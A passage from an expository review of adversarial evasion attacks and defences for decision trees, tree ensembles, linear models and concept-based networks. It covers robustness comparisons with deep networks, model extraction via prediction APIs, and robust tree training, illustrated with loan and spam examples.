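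The difficulty is a bigger problem for defenders, who have to show that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Chen and colleagues therefore settle for a guaranteed lower bound on the evasion distance. The crudest bound assumes that every tree gives its worst possible answer within the budget at once. Their method gets a tighter bound by merging trees into groups and, within each group, discarding combinations of leaves whose boxes don't overlap. On a digit classifier with 200 trees, trained to resist attack, they proved that 78% of test images were correctly classified and safe from any change of up to 0.2 per pixel. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the integer program.

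Training can make the search for an evading input harder or easier. Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program had still not finished after a day on a single digit when run against their hardened model. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* describes training ensembles with a restricted structure, so that a computer can check their robustness in little more time than it takes to read the model.

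### Faster attacks

Zhang and colleagues start from an input that already has the wrong label and note which leaf it reaches in each tree. They then look for a leaf in one tree that they can swap for another so that some input still reaches all the chosen leaves, has the wrong label and is closer to the original. They make the best such swap and repeat until no single swap helps. They only need to check trees with a threshold right at the current input, since swapping a leaf in any other tree can't bring the input closer to the original.

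Swapping leaves avoids a problem with attacks that follow the decision boundary. The boundary of a tree ensemble has many corners, and to get past one, an attacker may have to move away from the original input first. An attack that accepts only improvements gets stuck there, while a swap can jump straight to the other side. On a digit classifier with 200 trees for each of the ten digits, Zhang and colleagues measured the following under the L-infinity distance:

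| Attack | What it uses | Size of change (smallest possible = 1) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | Whole model | 1 | 375 |
| Leaf swapping | Whole model | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube | Queries | 4 | 4.42 |
| HSJA | Queries | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT | Queries | 13.93 | 3.7 |

Leaf swapping was about 1,600 times as fast as the integer program, but the changes it found were about twice as large. The three black-box attacks were slower than leaf swapping and found much larger changes. Testing this classifier only with SignOPT would make it seem 14 times as hard to evade as it is. Comparing that result with a white-box gradient attack on a neural network would heavily bias the comparison in favour of the trees.

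A different approach represents the ensemble as a network of points, one for each leaf, with a line between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) explains that a single input can reach a set of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when every pair in the set is connected. The attacker can build such a set one leaf at a time, trying the most promising leaves first. Cascioli and colleagues timed an attack of this kind, called Veritas, on the same XGBoost models as the integer program. It took between 6.4 seconds and 12 minutes to process 10,000 inputs. Veritas looks for the most confident wrong answer within the budget, which is often what a real attacker wants, rather than the smallest change.

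Cascioli and colleagues sped up both attacks further by exploiting the fact that adversarial examples for a given ensemble tend to change the same few features. In their digit and web-spam data, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. They used the first few hundred attacks to identify the commonly changed features, then held all the others fixed and removed every branch that the input could no longer reach. The smaller ensemble is quicker to search, and any adversarial example for it also works on the full one. This made the attacks 7.7 times as fast on average and up to 35 times as fast. The shortcut missed an average of 6.4% of the inputs that a full search could have attacked, but an attacker can run the full search on those.

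A defender could use the same regularity to check the few vulnerable features more carefully. For example, a bank that knew its model depended mainly on the reported debt ratio could ask for proof of debts.

### Glitches

In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study erratic outputs they call glitches, in which a model's output jumps and then jumps back as one feature rises slightly. For example, a university's model might reject a student with a grade of 8.6, accept one with 8.65 and reject one with 8.7, although the three are otherwise identical.

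They found one in an XGBoost model that estimates whether a breast lump is malignant. One of its inputs measures dents in the outlines of cells, and more dents usually mean a higher risk. With everything else fixed, the model gave these outputs:

| Mean concave points | Estimated likelihood of malignancy |
|---|---|
| 0.0507 | 0.80 |
| 0.0526 | 0.29 |
| 0.0539 | 0.71 |

Three oncologists independently confirmed that this makes no medical sense. The case is somewhat artificial, though, because no real patient could have this record. One of the fixed values is a standard error of −0.6, and a standard error can't be negative.

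A glitch requires two nearby thresholds on the same feature. A small tree seldom has them, but an ensemble of hundreds of trees has many. Chandra and colleagues searched for glitches by extending Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program to three inputs at once. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, but the search was again feasible in practice. They found glitches in all 15 models they examined, which had 4 to 1,000 trees. For five of the models, the search for the largest glitch reached its 5,000-second limit and returned the largest one found by then.

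Glitches matter for evasion because an input in the narrow middle strip has a very small evasion distance in both directions. Attackers who search by halving an interval also miss glitches, because they have no reason to look between two ends with the same label.

But glitches account for few of the adversarial examples near real data. Chandra and colleagues sampled test inputs for ten of the models and searched a small region around each. They found adversarial examples near 5,440 inputs but only 177 glitches, and three of the models had no glitches in these regions. They suspect that most glitches arise where training data is scarce, but haven't tested this.

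A model has no glitches if its output only rises or only falls as each feature increases. The loan tree has none, because a higher income or a lower debt ratio never turns an approval into a refusal. The applicant with a debt ratio of 0.43 can still evade the tree by reporting 0.39.

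## Are simple classifiers harder to evade than deep networks in direct tests?

Attackers can evade deep networks and every kind of simple classifier, so researchers have to attack both on the same task to learn which are harder to evade. Hardly anyone has done this with a scorecard, a rule list or a small decision tree. Most direct tests involve tree ensembles, logistic regression, or deep networks designed to be interpretable.

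### What a fair comparison holds equal

A direct test should train both models on the same records and features. An attacker can change far more in a photograph than in a table, so comparing a tree tested on tables with a network tested on photographs wouldn't reveal much about the models themselves.

The models should also be about equally accurate before the attack, because a classifier that rejects every loan applicant is impossible to evade but useless. For detectors such as spam filters, the threshold also matters, since a filter that flags more mail is harder to evade but blocks more legitimate mail. Researchers can account for this by setting every filter to the same false-alarm rate.

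A comparison needs to use the same distance measure and units for both models' perturbation budgets. It should preferably use more than one distance measure, because the ranking can reverse between them, as it did for the linear models A and B. The altered inputs also have to be possible, and the same rules about what an attacker can change should apply to every model.

The hardest condition to meet is using an attack that suits each model. The fast gradient sign method is useless against a decision tree but ideal against logistic regression, so a researcher who used it on both would probably rank the tree as more robust even if both could be evaded by changing the input by the same amount. Researchers also can't rank models by success rates alone when an attack succeeds against nearly every model, as Kazoom and colleagues' attack on tabular data did.

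### Tree ensembles and deep networks on three tables

Djilani and colleagues compared nine models on three tables of real data. The credit table has 28 features, the phishing table has 63 features of web addresses, and the hospital table has 186 features of intensive-care patients. Five of the models are deep networks designed for tables. Two more, TabPFN and TabICL, are foundation models, which their developers trained in advance on many artificial tables. They classify new rows by comparing them with labelled examples supplied at the time of use. The other two are a random forest and XGBoost.

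The researchers used two attacks. The first is a version of projected gradient descent that penalises changes that break the dataset's rules and repairs the row after each step. The second runs this method and then a genetic search. The search works on any model, but the gradient method can't run on the random forest or XGBoost, so the researchers used only the search on those two. The table shows each model's result, in per cent, before and after the combined attack.

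| Model | Credit | Phishing | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| STG (deep) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| VIME (deep) | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| TabTransformer (deep) | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| TabNet (deep) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
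| RLN (deep) | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| TabPFN (foundation) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL (foundation) | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

The figures that the paper calls robust accuracy are actually recall on one class, the share of phishing addresses that a model flags. Recall suits a study of evasion because phishers want bad addresses to pass as good ones and have no reason to make good addresses look bad. But recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flagged every address would score 100% before and after any attack.

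In the hospital results, the random forest flagged only 49.3% of the relevant patients before the attack, the lowest share of any model. But it was the best model in that table by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both classes into account. Its threshold for flagging patients seems to be stricter than the other models', and lowering it would have raised recall both before and after the attack. Even so, the attack made the random forest miss more than three-quarters of the cases it had caught, compared with a little over half for XGBoost.

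The robustness ranking varies by dataset. The forest came second of the nine models on credit and phishing but eighth on the hospital data. XGBoost came third, sixth and fifth. Deep networks took both first and last place on all three datasets, so a model's family is a poor guide to how well it withstands this attack. STG, the deep network that came first each time, also had the lowest Matthews coefficient on every dataset, which suggests that it traded some accuracy for robustness.

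The forest drops from second to fifth on the credit data if each model is judged by the most damaging attack in the study. Djilani and colleagues also tested the altered rows they had made for each model on the other models. The credit rows made for VIME cut the forest's recall to 6.5%, while the search aimed at the forest itself cut it to 27.5%. On the phishing data, no attack made for another model did as much damage to the forest as the direct search.

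Testing with gradient attacks alone also overstated the robustness of some deep models. On the phishing data, TabICL kept 82.9% recall against the gradient method alone but only 20.2% when the search followed it. On the credit data, adding the search cut TabTransformer's recall from 36.9% to 5.6%. A test that used search on the trees and only gradients on the networks would have made the networks look more robust than they are.

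The budget in these tests was large, and doubling it hardly changed the results for the two foundation models, except on the hospital data. The figures therefore mainly measure how often an attacker can find some valid row that evades the model, not how far that row is from the original.

One clear advantage of deep networks in the study is that training on adversarial examples can make them harder to evade. This training raised TabTransformer's recall under attack on the credit data from 5.6% to 69.9%, and its recall on unaltered rows rose to 74.5%. But the method isn't dependable. After the same training, TabNet no longer flagged anyone in the credit data, so its recall was zero even without an attack. Djilani and colleagues didn't train the random forest or XGBoost this way, so the study can't show whether tree ensembles would gain as much.

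### Logistic regression and deep networks

TabAttackBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, compares logistic regression with an ordinary neural network and two transformers on 11 tables, using five gradient-based attacks. Logistic regression is the only simple type of model it includes, so it doesn't test trees, scorecards or rule lists. A person could easily follow the regression's whole decision on the smallest table, which has five features, but on the largest table the regression has 105 weights.

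Logistic regression was the most vulnerable model on the eight tables that contain only numbers. Often, nearly all its predictions flipped once the attack budget passed a certain size. Attacks on the networks typically needed a larger budget. On the tables that mix numbers and categories, the transformers were harder to evade than both logistic regression and the ordinary network. The difference was clearest on a table of census records, where three of the four models had almost the same accuracy.

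Several features of the test favour the networks. One is that He and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model's answer is wrong afterwards, even if it was already wrong before. On a table of house prices, logistic regression was 70% accurate and the ordinary network 86%, so before any attack the "success rate" was already 30% against the regression and 14% against the network. This can't be the whole explanation, because on two of the numerical tables logistic regression's accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best network's.

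The attacks are a more serious problem. They are exact or nearly exact on a linear model but can miss adversarial examples for a network. On a breast-cancer table, one transformer sometimes held up better when the attack was allowed larger changes. That would be impossible with a perfect attack, which could still make the smaller changes. He et al. mention gradient masking as a possible cause. On the mixed tables, most of the attacks changed almost none of the categorical columns when run against the networks. Three of these, the L-infinity attacks, changed about half of those columns when run against the regression. The benchmark doesn't require altered rows to be valid, so a "married" column that should hold 0 or 1 could end up at 0.3.

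The distances measured by He and colleagues don't support their further suggestion that linear boundaries may take larger changes to cross. They based this suggestion, which would contradict their other results, on the altered rows for logistic regression usually lying furthest from the originals. But the one-step attack uses its whole budget even when a smaller change would be enough, so these distances don't show the smallest change needed for evasion.

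The benchmark is therefore fair evidence that logistic regression has no general advantage over deep networks, and weaker evidence that it is worse.

### Do stronger penalties on the weights help?

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* provides the best experimental support for simpler models. Demontis and colleagues tested whether smoother models are harder to evade, using linear support vector machines, support vector machines with an RBF kernel, logistic regression, ridge regression and small neural networks. They trained a more complex and a less complex version of each by changing how strongly training penalised the model's weights or its errors. The two versions had similar accuracy on ordinary data.

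One task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with a limit on the L2 size of the attacker's changes. The test was repeated ten times on different samples of the data. In all five cases, the less complex version had smaller gradients and made fewer mistakes under a white-box attack, and the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Fooling the less complex models required larger changes, which were easier to see.

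The second task was to detect malicious Android apps from 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but remove none, so that the malicious code would still work. All the detectors had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The less complex version of each algorithm was again harder to evade.

These experiments meet most of the conditions for a fair comparison, but they compare versions of the same algorithm. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient sizes can't be compared across algorithms. On the digits, the weakly penalised logistic regression had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable model. Across algorithms, they found that the nonlinear models tended to be less vulnerable than the linear ones.

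A stronger penalty on the weights also doesn't necessarily make a model easier to interpret. A neural network with 50 units in each of two hidden layers has the same number of connections whether its weights are large or small. The result supports the argument that smoothness protects a model, and this reason to penalise weights applies as much to deep networks as to linear models.

The researchers also attacked random forests of 30 trees, using examples made for the other models in the study. Small changes to the digit images were enough to change the label. For example, one condition in a tree labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 9 if not. The attack changed the label by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028, about seven of the 255 brightness levels.

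Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the trees' thresholds, which come from values that occur in the training data. If a pixel is nearly always black in one class, its threshold can be barely above black. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross such a threshold on every path through a tree.

The forests were much more robust on the Android data, where the attacker could change only a few features, which were unlikely to affect all 30 trees at once. But these changes were designed for other models, and an attacker aiming at the forest would look for the few features that affect the most trees. Kantchelian and colleagues used such attacks to compare models on digits, and found that tree ensembles were the easiest to evade under every distance measure.

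### A limit on linear classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) prove in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that no training method can make a linear classifier both accurate and robust if the averages of the two classes lie close together. This gives a mathematical reason to expect some simple models to do worse.

The proof starts from the L2 distance formula for linear classifiers, the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector w. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the classifier makes no mistakes. The average size of the score is then half the difference between the two classes' average scores, or

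½ · w·(m₁ − m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average inputs of each class. Dividing by the length of w leaves the part of ½(m₁ − m₂) that points in the direction of w, and this part can't be longer than the whole. If the classifier makes mistakes, the limit is looser. For a classifier with no constant term, the full result is

average evasion distance ≤ ½ · ‖m₁ − m₂‖ + 2MR

where ‖m₁ − m₂‖ is the L2 distance between the averages, M is the largest L2 norm of any input and R is the error rate. The second term allows for classifiers that are robust because they ignore the input, such as one that gives everyone the same answer.

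Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the limit with small images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. In images of two by two pixels, the line starts with a brightness of 1 and the background with 0. Every pixel is then made 0.05 brighter in vertical images and 0.05 darker in horizontal ones. On average, the two classes differ only in this slight shift in brightness. A linear classifier can separate them perfectly by adding up the pixel values, but an attacker can fool it by dimming or brightening the image a little. Its average evasion distance is only 0.1, and no error-free linear classifier can do better.

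A classifier that multiplies pixels together can detect the direction of the line. One that works has the score

(top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right)

which is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, because the added brightness cancels out. To bring the score to zero, the attacker has to make two opposite corners equally bright by moving each of them by 0.5. That is an L2 distance of about 0.71, seven times the limit for linear classifiers.

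The formula is short enough for a person to follow, so the example isn't evidence against readable models. A four-leaf decision tree also works. It checks whether each of the two left-hand pixels is brighter than 0.5, then labels the image "vertical" if both results are the same and "horizontal" if they differ. Its evasion distance is at least 0.45 for every image. The linear classifier is fragile in this task because it can't represent the direction of a line, a limitation that other simple models don't share.

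Fawzi and colleagues then tested support vector machines of increasing flexibility on handwritten 4s and 5s, with each image scaled to an L2 norm of 1.

| Support vector machine | Error on test images | Average evasion distance found |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| RBF, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| RBF, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 |

A narrow RBF kernel responds only to inputs very similar to stored examples, which makes the model more flexible than a wide kernel does. The theorem limits an error-free linear classifier to a distance of 0.14 on this data, and the narrow RBF model reached more than twice that. For comparison, an image was on average 0.72 away from the nearest image of the other digit. The distances for the curved models are upper bounds from an imperfect attack, so their true advantage over the linear model may be smaller.

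The lead almost disappeared on photographs of aeroplanes and cars. The linear model had a distance of 0.04 and the others had distances between 0.03 and 0.06, though the others made fewer errors. More flexible models can be more robust, but the theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will make them so.

The paper tests the effect of depth more directly with image networks. Fawzi and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on photographs of ten kinds of object. They stopped training early where necessary so that each network had an error rate of about 35%. The two-layer network was clearly harder to evade than the one-layer network, but a third layer added little. Widening a one-layer network made almost no difference. All of these networks, and two much deeper ones with 16 and 19 layers, were still easy to fool.

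These results are compatible with those of Demontis and colleagues. A model benefits from enough flexibility to represent what distinguishes the classes, and from a penalty that keeps it from reacting to everything else. A strongly penalized linear classifier gets only the second benefit.

### Deep networks with human concepts

Some researchers try to make a deep network interpretable by basing its answers on concepts that people use. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour or beak shape, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone, usually with a linear layer. A prototype model computes its answer from the input's similarity to stored examples. A person can follow the last step in either kind of model, but a deep network still produces the concepts or similarities, so neither is a simple classifier. Both can still be used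 to test whether meaningful features resist attack.

The most favourable result comes from Hoedt and colleagues' study of music. It compared a black-box network with the interpretable network, which predicts emotions from seven musical qualities, and with the twin, which was not trained on those qualities. The emotion data were 360 film soundtrack excerpts. The researchers also hardened copies of the black box and the twin by training them on adversarial examples in every fifth pass through the data.

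The researchers trained each network ten times from different starting points and attacked it with an iterated gradient method on the 36 excerpts they had set aside for testing. Because the networks predict numbers instead of labels, the researchers tried to push the predictions as far as possible from the listeners' ratings and measured how much the average error grew.

The interpretable network's error grew far less than the black box's or the twin's, and about as much as the hardened networks'. Its differences from the black box and the twin were both highly significant, with t-values of 13.0 and 12.1 on 359 degrees of freedom. Those degrees of freedom imply 360 pairs of measurements, which matches 36 excerpts in ten runs. Ten measurements on the same excerpt aren't independent, so the t-values make the result look more certain than it is.

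One of the comparison's two larger weaknesses is that the interpretable network was less accurate before the attack. Its predictions correlated with the listeners' ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.73 for the black box and 0.70 for the twin. The hardened networks had similarly low correlations, at 0.67 and 0.66. However, average errors before the attack were almost the same for all the networks, so the loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain the gap.

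The other weakness is that the interpretable network had more training data. To learn the seven qualities, it also trained on 5,000 rated snippets of music, while the black box and the twin had only the film excerpts. The extra recordings and second task might make a network more robust whether or not the task means anything to people. Comparison with the twin rules out the network's architecture as the explanation, but not the extra data. A better control would train on the same 5,000 snippets to predict something with no musical meaning.

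If the argument about meaningful features is right, the changes that fooled the interpretable network should sound like changes in the music. Hoedt and colleagues also didn't test this, and they note that they studied only one model and one task.

### Why studies of concept models disagree

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, describe two earlier studies of image classifiers that reached opposite conclusions. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that concept bottleneck models kept more of their accuracy than ordinary networks under weak and moderate attacks. Sinha and colleagues (2023) argued that a concept layer gives attackers something new to attack. According to *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Rasheed and colleagues tested whether attacks changed the final label, while Sinha and colleagues tested whether attacks changed the concepts the model predicted.

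*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists three attacks from work by Sinha and colleagues, which erase a concept, introduce one, or do both. The predicted label stays the same, so none of these is an evasion attack by the definition used here, but they would mislead a person who relies on the concepts to check the model.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, had already run a similar attack on handwritten digits. They altered images of a 9 so that a self-explaining network still classified them as 9 but produced nearly the same concepts as it did for a 2. A prototype model still labelled an altered 2 as a 2, although the closest stored example was now a 0. The attack could alter each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full range, a large change, but the digits remained legible.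 Zheng and colleagues explain that the designers had stabilised only the step from concepts to label, leaving the network that extracts the concepts unprotected.

Zhang and colleagues compared final labels directly by building a concept bottleneck model and an ordinary classifier on the same pretrained image network. They used an image generator to vary pictures, either by adding small random changes to the numbers the generator turns into a picture or by switching concepts, such as a wing colour, on or off. They tested only pictures to which both models had given the same label beforehand.

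On pictures of birds, the concept model changed its answer more often than the ordinary one at every level of both kinds of change. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the difference for switching five of the 15 concepts remained statistically significant. On a second dataset with ten broad classes, such as cars and cats, both models almost always kept their answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability alone doesn't make a model robust, and that the outcome depends on the task, the number of concepts and the kind of change.

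This part of the study samples changes at random instead of searching for the worst one, so it measures something milder than evasion. Switching five concepts may also turn a bird into a different species, so a new answer could be right. The result doesn't conflict with that of Hoedt and colleagues, because their network learned its concepts during training, while the network shared by both models here never had to. If meaningful features do protect a model, the protection may come from learning the concepts during training and not from the readable final layer.

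Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, argues that the concept layer makes models more vulnerable. In a classifier for 15 bird species with 312 concepts, an average change of 0.46 in the concept values was enough to flip the label. A training method meant to prevent this raised the figure to over 4,200. But an attacker couldn't make a change that large. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. The study includes no ordinary network for comparison, and it measures changes in the concept values, whereas a real attacker has to change the picture. It therefore gives little reason to think that concept models are easier to evade than other deep networks.

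## Does a readable model help its attacker or its defender?

In most of these direct tests, the researchers gave the attacker full access to every model. Outside the laboratory, how much each side knows depends partly on how easy the model is to read. Applicants who have seen a short scorecard can exploit it, but the bank can also work out exactly how they would do so and change the scorecard.

### Copying a secret model

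An organisation that publishes a scorecard gives everyone white-box access to it. A patient who wants to screen negative for sleep apnoea can see from the scorecard described earlier that hiding hypertension lowers their score by 4 points. Publishing a deep network's weights also gives white-box access, but exploiting them takes software and some skill. Once a model is published, readability helps non-experts attack it more than it helps experts.

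Keeping a simple model secret may not protect it for long if anyone can query it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models using only queries, an attack they call model extraction, and they name evasion as one reason to do it. They trained the target models themselves and attacked some of them through Amazon's and BigML's commercial prediction services.

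Logistic regression is the easiest to copy. It turns its score into a probability p, and anyone can reverse that step:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each query gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them. If the toy spam filter, with its score of 2a − b, returned probabilities, the spammer could recover it in three queries. An email with both rates at zero gets 50%, which converts to a score of 0, so the filter has no constant. Setting a to 1 gives 88.1%, or a score of 2, which is the weight on a. Setting b to 1 instead gives 26.9%, or a score of −1, which is the weight on b.

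Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and never more than 113, to copy a model trained on one of their two-class datasets. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When the target returned only labels, Lowd and Meek's method of searching for the boundary took about 2,050 queries on average. Repeatedly retraining a copy on the inputs it classified with the least confidence took 827 queries to reach more than 99% agreement.

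Neural networks can be copied in much the same way, but they take more queries because they are more complex. On census records with five classes, a logistic regression with 530 parameters took 530 queries to copy perfectly. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units had 2,225 parameters, and after 11,125 queries, about 20 times as many, the copy agreed with it on 99.96% of test records.

Decision trees need a different method, because their confidence values don't vary smoothly with the input. Tramèr and colleagues used those values to identify leaves. Suppose the loan form returned "refuse, 77% confident" for the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.43 and an income of 42, and each of the other three leaves had its own percentage. Any other application that gets the same answer has probably reached the same leaf. The attacker finds the limits of that leaf by varying one entry at a time, repeatedly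 halving the interval to locate where the answer changes. Each new answer reveals a new leaf, and the attacker repeats the process there.

The attack recovered every path of a 26-leaf BigML tree for credit decisions in 1,722 queries. BigML also accepted applications with blank entries, and answered from the point in the tree where it needed the missing entry. That let the attacker uncover the tree from the top down, in 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes. A tree with 318 leaves took 29,609 queries even with blank entries. If neighbouring leaves share the same label and confidence, the attack can miss the condition that separates them.

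By default, Amazon's service produced something close to a scorecard. It divided each numerical feature into bands and fitted a logistic regression with a weight for each band. The researchers found the edges of the bands by binary search and then solved for the weights. Copying a model of census incomes took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents.

In Papernot and colleagues' experiment, surrogate models trained on a decision tree's labels agreed with the tree on fewer than half of the test digits. A tree loses this advantage if the service running it also returns confidence values. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to extract trees from labels alone, but an applicant who wants one loan needs only one threshold, not the whole tree, and can find it from labels by binary search.

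### Gaming a rule and meeting it

Once applicants know that the bank wants a debt ratio below 0.40, some may evade the classifier by leaving a car loan off the form, while others may pay off some debt, which isn't evasion.

A third applicant is harder to classify. He borrows from a relative to clear a credit card the day before applying, then runs the card up again the day after to pay the relative back. Every entry on the form may be true, but he is no more likely to repay the loan. The difference between gaming a rule and meeting it is whether the change affects the outcome the bank is trying to predict, which no distance between two records can measure.

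Publishing a bank's readable lending rule helps both applicants who want to meet its standard and applicants who want to game it. The first group benefits because people can't work towards a standard they don't know. How much the bank loses to the second group depends on which features the rule uses. Lower debt makes repayment easier, so a rule about debt gives people a reason to improve their finances. A rule that rewards applying in the morning can only be gamed, because the time of application doesn't affect anyone's finances. The bank can easily find and delete such a line in a scorecard, while a deep network may depend on the time of application without anyone at the bank noticing.

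### What a defender can check

The defender of a single tree or linear model can compute the exact evasion distance of every input. For the loan tree, this shows which false entry could have changed a decision. If the tree approves someone with a debt ratio of 0.39 and an income of 42, the bank should ask for proof of debts, because a slightly higher ratio would have led to refusal. If the ratio is 0.20, a false income is a more plausible danger than a false debt ratio.

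Exact checks take much longer as models grow. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program on random forests of different sizes and found that the time needed rose roughly exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees. With a tenth as many trees, the check ran from 10 to more than 1,000 times as fast.

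A defender can also find out in advance how much robustness the data allow. Suppose two borrowers are alike except that one had a debt ratio of 0.38 and repaid, while the other had 0.41 and defaulted. If each can shift the ratio by 0.02, both can report 0.395, and no classifier can be right about both. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2022) match as many such pairs as possible without using anyone twice. Any model, including a deep network, can be made to get at least one member of each pair wrong, so the number of pairs sets a ceiling on robust accuracy. When every feature could move by a tenth of its range, the ceiling for a dataset on printing faults did not change. For data on blood donors, no model could do better than predicting the most common outcome for everyone.

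If the ceiling is low, the defender needs better features. With a five-line scorecard, the bank can consider how hard each entry would be to fake. An applicant can easily make up an employer's name on a form, but an income confirmed by the tax office is hard to falsify. The bank can feasibly check five entries for every applicant, but not 5,000.

Another option is to make the threshold strict enough to allow for cheating. If applicants can hide up to 0.05 of their debt ratio, the bank can lower its threshold from 0.40 to 0.35. It then rejects everyone whose true ratio is above 0.40, even if they lie, but an applicant whose true ratio is 0.37 can get a loan only by cheating. An operator can move a deep network's threshold too, but can't easily tell how much a given lie changes the score.

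### Classifiers that padding cannot fool

A classifier is monotone if raising a feature can only push its decision in one direction. A malware detector that counts suspicious keywords and gives none of them a negative weight is monotone, so adding content to a file can't make it look less suspicious. Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors, which only added keywords, would fail against such a detector no matter how many it added.

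The protection depends on how the defender defines the features. If a filter measures the share of an email's words that are about money, a spammer can lower that share by adding neutral text, even though no word has a negative weight. To prevent this, the filter has to count those words instead. It also has to ignore all evidence that a message is legitimate, which will probably cause more false alarms. A spammer who replaces suspicious words with synonyms still gets through, because this lowers the counts.

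A person can quickly see whether a short scorecard is monotone. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* proves that a scorecard is monotone if every condition requires a feature to be at least some value and earns positive points. Designers can also make large tree ensembles monotone, so monotone models don't have to be readable.

### Choosing splits for the worst case

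These defences mostly adjust a finished model or its inputs, but defenders can also train a tree with the attacker in mind. Ordinary training tries many thresholds on each feature and picks the one that best separates the classes, even if examples lie very close to it. Chen and colleagues instead score each threshold as if an attacker had already moved the examples.

Take eight borrowers who can each shift their debt ratio by 0.03:

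| Outcome | Debt ratios |
|---|---|
| Repaid | 0.20, 0.25, 0.38, 0.39 |
| Defaulted | 0.41, 0.42, 0.55, 0.60 |

A threshold of 0.40 perfectly separates the borrowers who repay from those who don't, so ordinary training selects it. But the four borrowers between 0.38 and 0.42 can all cross it. If they do, half of each group ends up on each side, and the threshold predicts repayment no better than chance, so its worst-case score is zero.

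At a threshold of 0.315, no borrower is close enough to cross. Two of the four borrowers who repaid are above it and so are misclassified, which leaves six of the eight classified correctly, with or without an attack. The threshold of 0.40 gets all eight right before an attack but only four after one. The worst-case rule therefore selects 0.315, or the equally good 0.485 on the other side of 0.40. Choosing 0.315 is like lowering the blood-alcohol limit, except that the training method uses the data to determine how far to move the threshold.

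In Chen and colleagues' ten-point illustration, the ordinary choice of split falls from 80% accuracy to zero under attack, while a split on a different feature stays at 70%. Finding the exact worst case is hard when many examples lie near a threshold, so their method approximates it. For single trees, it looks for the moves that bring the two classes' shares on each side as close together as possible. For boosted trees, it checks only four cases, in which the nearby examples all stay put, go left, go right or swap sides.

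They tested the method on single trees of depth four or five, which a patient reader could follow. The table gives the average exact evasion distance under the L-infinity measure, with each feature running from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary tree | Accuracy, robust tree | Evasion distance, ordinary tree | Evasion distance, robust tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.17 | 0.46 |
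| Diabetes | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 92.9% | 98.6% | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Evading the robust trees took changes about three times as large. The test sets were small, and the gain in accuracy on the radar data amounts to four records. The diabetes result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ignores its input is always hard to evade, and this tree is little more accurate than such a model. It is right 68.8% of the time, while always predicting the more common class would be right about 65% of the time.

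Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary boosted trees on handwritten digits, varying the depth and number of trees. These ensembles remained much easier to evade than the robustly trained ones, however shallow the trees were.

### An attacker who sees the finished tree

In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) argue that a real attacker isn't limited to the four cases this approach considers. They also object that the method assumes a particular attack at each split, while a real attacker chooses an attack after seeing the whole tree.

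They illustrate the second problem with seven examples whose correct scores are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The loss is the sum of the squared errors. An ordinary tree with one condition gives the first three examples a score of −1 and the other four a score of 2, for a loss of 2. The attacker can push the third example across the threshold, so that it gets a score of 2 and the loss rises to 5. Training that accounts for this attack changes the two scores to −1.5 and 1.6, which reduces the loss under attack to 3.7.

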